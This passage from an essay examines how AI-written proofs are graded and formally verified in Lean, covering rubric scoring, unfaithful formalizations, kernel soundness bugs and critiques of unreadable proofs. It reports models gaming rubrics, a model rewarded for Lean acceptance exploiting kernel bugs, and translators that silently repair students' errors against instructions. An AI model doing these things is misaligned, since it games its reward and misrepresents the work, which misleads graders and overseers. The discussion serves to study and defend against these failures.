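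Part of the difficulty comes from adding up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. In the √2 scheme, the flawed attempt earns 5/7 of the reward without reaching a contradiction. As one alternative, the paper describes giving credit for a group of items only if all of them hold. If the scheme gave 1 point for deriving p² = 2q² and 6 points only for getting all four other steps right, the flawed attempt would score 1. But a model that is close to a proof would then get little more reward than one that has barely started.

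Other methods change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faults in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric items at each step so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. It also uses a stronger judge to check whether the training judge is overrating the answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu* adds penalties whenever the model finds a new way to exploit the rubric. Each of these methods still relies on a judge to recognise a bad answer.

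For code, the survey describes a reward that combines a rubric with running the program, so a program that appears to meet the rubric but doesn't work gets no reward. The closest equivalent for an ordinary written proof, which can't be run, is to translate it into a formal language and have a computer check every step.

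## Computer-checked proofs and what remains for the human reader

In the strictest kind of proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form. The steps are too small for people to want to write or read, but a computer can check them, and AI models now write millions of them.

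Verifying a theorem in Lean takes five steps.

1. **State the claim in Lean's language.** "No fraction has the square 2" becomes `¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2`, where ℚ stands for the fractions. Most standard definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that volunteers maintain.
2. **Supply the proof.** A person or an AI model can write it, with the help of small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps.
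3. **Run the kernel.** This is a small program that checks every step against Lean's rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be trusted, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how.
4. **List the axioms.** A careless or dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom, or skip a step with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean can print everything a proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms.
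5. **Confirm faithfulness.** A person has to decide whether the formal statement says the same thing as the informal claim.

Lean's kernel checks every step by fixed rules. The flawed proof that √2 is irrational, which earned 5 out of 7 points under the marking scheme, would fail in Lean because it cannot reach a contradiction without a fraction in lowest terms. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, the kernel verifies only the exact formal statement it is given, under the definitions supplied. Its acceptance does not show that the statement is the intended one, or that the result is new or interesting.

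### How Lean can prove the wrong statement

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. Lean requires division to return a number for every input, so by convention 1/0 is 0. This saves users from proving that a denominator isn't zero every time they write a fraction. It also means Lean accepts the theorem "some real number x has 1/x = 0", with x = 0 as the proof. In ordinary mathematics the statement is false, since 1/x is never zero. To express the ordinary meaning, the author has to add the condition that x is not 0, and Lean can then disprove the statement.

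A theorem can also hold only because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, the claim that every infinite, strictly decreasing sequence of integers contains a prime is false, because −1, −2, −3, … contains none. But if the translator writes ℕ, the integers from 0 upwards, instead of ℤ, which includes the negative ones, no sequence satisfies the assumptions, because an infinite sequence in ℕ cannot keep decreasing. Any conclusion then follows, so Lean accepts the theorem, just as it would accept that every such sequence contains the number 17.

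In both examples every step is valid and the list of axioms contains nothing suspect. Software can catch some of these faults, for instance by searching for an object that satisfies all the assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) applies such checks to collections of Lean problems, but concludes that detecting many defects still requires understanding what the statement was supposed to mean.

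### How often formal statements are unfaithful

Even careful people get a substantial share of statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then exposed mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven other theorems, the original paper had left out a (usually trivial) assumption that the theorem needs to be true. The researchers fixed everything before release, and nobody has reported a further mistake. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, had merged 511 corrections for its 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026, about one for every seven statements, although some may have needed more than one.

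If a problem has a single answer but Lean proves both that it is 12 and that it is 15, the formal statement must be a bad translation. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on machine-translated competition problems. In one experiment, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%. So at least 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were unfaithful. The test can't detect a wrong statement that has only one provable answer. In a separate screening of statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems. Two judges reviewed 225 flagged statements and both called 17 of them faithful, but changed their minds when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

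Translation errors matter most when the original argument is wrong, and they are much more common there. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The step would not compile in Lean as written, so the system revised it until it did, and corrected the slip despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A grader who relied on the Lean version would have marked those steps correct.

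The rates also depend on how strictly faithfulness is defined. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 labelled translations under a rule that a formal statement may differ from the text only by conversions a reader sees at a glance. Of the 150 previously labelled consistent, 56 failed. Some of these may be mathematically equivalent to the original, so the failure count partly reflects a judgment about how much rewriting a reader should have to tolerate. But people also plainly miss errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test on 227 textbook statements, a majority of human judges accepted at least three translations that could be shown in Lean to be unfaithful.

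Checking faithfulness is therefore another grading task, with its own noise and missed errors. It is usually a far smaller task than refereeing the proof, because the judge reads only the final statement and the definitions it uses, though those definitions may rest on others. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code. The team and one of the original paper's authors traced every definition in the main theorem down to Lean's basic concepts, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions. A separate comparator tool confirmed that the theorem the code proved was identical to a target statement written elsewhere, so the people and the kernel were checking the same claim.

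### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, but the written proof that people read may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) made this argument in October in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, and news outlets soon reported that computer-checked proofs did not match their written versions.

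Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof.

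The other two examples come from OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The paper and the Lean code also bound the effect of pressure by different formulas, derived by different methods.

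Neither mismatch suggests that the main theorem is false. The Lean proof reaches it with the weaker lemma, so the stronger one is unnecessary. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Their sample is two toy problems and two passages they picked from a long paper, so it shows that mismatches occur but not how often.

Their explanation for the mismatches is convincing and fits the results from *LeanSide*. The AI model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, without checking that the reasoning still matches the original. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. They add the theoretical result that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is faithful on every possible text but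 leaves open how often a good translator fails on ordinary papers.

The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper, since the Lean proof may establish only a weaker version. It also matters to a company training a model to write readable proofs. If the reward depends on a Lean translation, the model can get credit for an argument that the translator repaired.

Authors can reduce the problem by documenting how the paper corresponds to the formal code. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The code's documentation links each numbered statement and proof step to its formal version and lists the differences in form. The human author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the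 main Lean definitions and statements.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Formalizing a long proof used to take years. Fifteen people needed six years to formalize the odd-order theorem, an important part of the theory of finite groups, according to 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026). In September 2026, Lance Fortnow observed on his blog, Computational Complexity, that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more because AI can generate it.

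Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The agents produced 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

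The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover the proof. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical direction, occasionally telling them which part to do next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to a platform, developed by Peng and collaborators, that tracks which theorems depend on which.

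People had little left to check, because the proof uses only the three standard axioms and a comparator confirmed that its final theorem matches Mathlib's short statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since experts had long been sure that the theorem was true. He expects the same methods to find errors in the literature and reduce referees' work.

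### Errors in the longest proof in mathematics

Two months later, a formalization did find such errors. It covered the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the whole proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the project divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

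Most of the errors the work exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result used to show that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a new result that fills the gap.

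The false assertion had been in print for 40 years, in a proof that many specialists relied on. Mathematicians had good reason to look for gaps, because they had already found a large one after announcing in 1983 that the classification was complete. They closed it in 2004 with a work of more than 1,200 pages. Many referees compare a theorem with known facts, but doing so would have given them no reason to suspect the Unbalanced Group Theorem, because the theorem itself is correct.

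Thirty-four can't be taken as a complete count of the serious errors in those 15,000 pages, because an AI translator can repair a flawed step without recording it, and the agents may have proved a result their own way without noticing that the original argument was flawed. The count also includes departures of quite different severity. But the project shows that some errors in important published proofs lasted for decades.

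### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he did not publish one. A referee reading 20 pages a day would have needed more than 34 years to finish it.

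Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The developers of Lean and Mathlib answered all four within a day. The table follows 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026).

| Question | How the Lean and Mathlib communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement faithful? | The code uses Mathlib's statement, which Lean experts and number theorists had already reviewed repeatedly |
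| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it independently without errors and exported identical proof files |
| Does it prove that statement? | They wrote a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that the theorems match |
| Could it rely on a bug in the kernel? | They ran the exported proof through the official kernel and several independently written checkers |

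Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Mathlib and Lean communities then declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also addresses the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

Because the statement was already in Mathlib, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof, and the statement's reviewers had no stake in this result. By contrast, the author of a new theory usually has to write the definitions and the proof together.

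On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Even a reader who found no problems would have had much weaker grounds for confidence than the Lean check gives.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that both come with Lean versions. Lean's kernel can check the steps, but a person has to read the definitions carefully. Roughly, VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree does not grow too fast and that can be computed with few additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class with the same limit on degree. If a translator left the limit out of the definition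 of VP, repeated squaring would compute x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on with one more multiplication each, so polynomials of enormous degree would belong to VP but not to VNP. The two classes would then differ for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept a short proof of "VP ≠ VNP" that has no bearing on the real problem.

### Bugs in the checker

Like any program, the kernel can have bugs. A bug that lets it accept a false statement is especially serious, because any other statement can then be proved from the false one. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe such a bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs, which uses a comparator, was safe. Six days later, the developers fixed another bug that could be exploited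 even when that procedure was used. In September, Trail of Bits announced one more in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and it has since been patched.

The usual protection is to run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote. Like double marking, this helps as long as the two checkers do not share their mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, runs well over a dozen checkers on the same tests, but not all the checkers are independent. One of them, lean4lean, derives from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

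A second, independent proof checker protects better against accidents than against an attacker. Nanoda, a popular independent checker, did not have the bug that Lean fixed on 28 July. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, built a false proof that exploited both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so both programs accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Lean's fix, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof even before Lean's official kernel was repaired. Anyone who relies on a second checker therefore needs current versions of both.

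Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a bug by chance, since each exploit requires an odd construction that ordinary mathematics doesn't need. AI training makes exploits somewhat more likely, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug. The models in the previous section similarly learned to satisfy a rubric without answering well.

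Another protection is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, verified parts of a Lean kernel in Lean itself and found one bug of this kind. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they are sound if standard set theory is. When somebody finds a bug, anyone can rerun the repaired checker on all the old proofs, while journals have no comparably easy way to referee old papers again.

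### Pseudo-formalization

Many proofs have no Lean version, because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need or because nobody has paid for the translation. Barkallah and colleagues, whose benchmark draws on First Proof's June reports, propose an intermediate form, written in ordinary language but structured like a formal proof.

An AI model rewrites the proof as modules, each with the premises it may use, a conclusion, and an argument from one to the other. The model also records which modules rely on which, and this reliance may not be circular. An AI model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct but confirming that their premises hold wherever the argument uses those modules. Finally, another model collects the objections and decides which are serious enough to reject the proof.

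An example from the 2024 IMO shows the kind of error this can catch. One module proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later module treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader of continuous prose could easily misremember the earlier result as the stronger claim, but the difference is easier to see when the premise stands directly above the argument.

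On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, the method and a direct reading by the same model both found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the method raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage in finding errors was clearer on 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. This fits the idea that splitting a proof helps more when the proof is long, because each check stays short regardless of the proof's length.

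To miss fewer errors, the researchers repeat the whole procedure and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. If each run has an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, eight runs will all miss it 0.4% of the time. But if each run also has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof, eight runs together reject 57% of correct proofs. Runs of the same model make some of the same mistakes, so in practice the first figure would be higher and the second lower.

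Pseudo-formalization has the main weaknesses of Lean translation, and it lacks the certainty of Lean's kernel because an AI model, which can be wrong, does the checking instead. The rewriting can repair or distort the proof, so the method includes an optional comparison with the original. The result is best seen as a careful referee's report, with each objection tied to a short passage that a person can check.

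### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis opposed plans to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify, generalise and use the proof. Long mechanical proofs, they argued, would never go through this process because nobody would want to read them. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026), DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, many of which came with Lean proofs. They have three main objections.

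#### Who checks the definitions?

Euler's formula for a solid with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before settling which solids the formula covered. A computer in 1750 could have checked the formula for whatever definition of a solid someone supplied, but not whether that was the definition they wanted. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI translators to make subtle mistakes of this kind and then produce correct proofs of trivial or irrelevant statements.

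The measured error rates support them on this point. The objection is weak for the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, whose definitions mathematicians settled long ago, and strong for a paper that introduces new concepts. But they also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems as people keep refining the definitions. The classification of finite simple groups and the proofs of Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis had all passed by then.

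#### Who checks the checker?

A reader of a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it. DeMillo and Lipton add that a single false lemma in a shared library could support a vast amount of false mathematics. They cite the summer's bugs and say that independent checkers also failed because they shared blind spots. But in the bug of 28 July, at least, the two checkers had unrelated flaws, and combining them took deliberate effort.

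The regress is real, but it also applies to human referees. A mathematician who cites the classification relies on 15,000 pages that no single person is known to have read in full. The social process that DeMillo and Lipton trust failed to catch the false assertion of 1986 for 40 years, until a formalization exposed it. Specialists then helped repair it, which is also a reason to keep them involved.

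#### What use is a proof nobody can read?

DeMillo and Lipton think a Lean certificate conveys a single bit of information, verified or not. People value a proof because they can take its ideas and use them elsewhere, and because a failed proof can lead to new mathematics. In their view, a proof that nobody can read isn't a proof. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the argument and answer the audience's questions.

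Many people who favour formal verification agree with much of this. Anthropic writes that a formal proof should not replace a readable one, though formal proof may be the only practical way to keep up with the volume of AI-written results. Aaronson expects the Riemann proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts theorems verified in Lean but considers doing so close to an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can do the sceptic's checking mechanically, but a mathematician who works through the objections also improves their intuition.

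Part of the dispute is about what the word "proof" means. If a proof is whatever justifies believing a theorem, the Riemann code is one. Experts were confident in it before anyone understood it, and their confidence contradicts the 1979 claim that belief comes only after reading. But the code's 17 million lines of Lean do not yet qualify if a proof has to make its readers understand why the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, still requires publication and at least two years of general acceptance before it considers an award.

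Formal verification of software has also gone further than the 1979 paper expected. By 2009, a team had verified seL4, the core of an operating system. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that the team had to revise its formal specifications many times before they matched the intended behaviour, which is the same difficulty that arises with definitions.

### Reasoning that Lean cannot check

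Lean's kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but it can't establish whether assumptions about the world are true. In the BMJ's experiments, many reviewers failed to notice that a trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. A Lean proof could confirm that a statistical test is valid for randomly assigned patients, and a program could recompute the result, but neither would reveal that the assignment wasn't random.

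Other arguments support a conclusion without proving it. A historian weighs conflicting documents, a doctor infers a diagnosis from symptoms, and an economist forecasts the effect of a tax. One can write such an argument as a calculation with probabilities and have a computer check the arithmetic, but the dispute among experts is usually over which probabilities to use. A lawyer who argues that a contract term is "reasonable" has a similar problem, because any formal definition of "reasonable" would assume an answer to the question in dispute.

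Mathematics contains reasoning of this sort too. A mathematician may argue that a conjecture is probably true because it holds in a thousand cases, that one definition is more natural than another, or that a proof explains more than its rival. Even within a proof, some sentences announce a plan or describe a picture without making a claim that could be true or false. *LeanSide* sometimes turned vague or non-factual sentences in students' proofs into stronger claims than the students had meant. In First Proof's third round, referees scored attribution and exposition, which no kernel can check.
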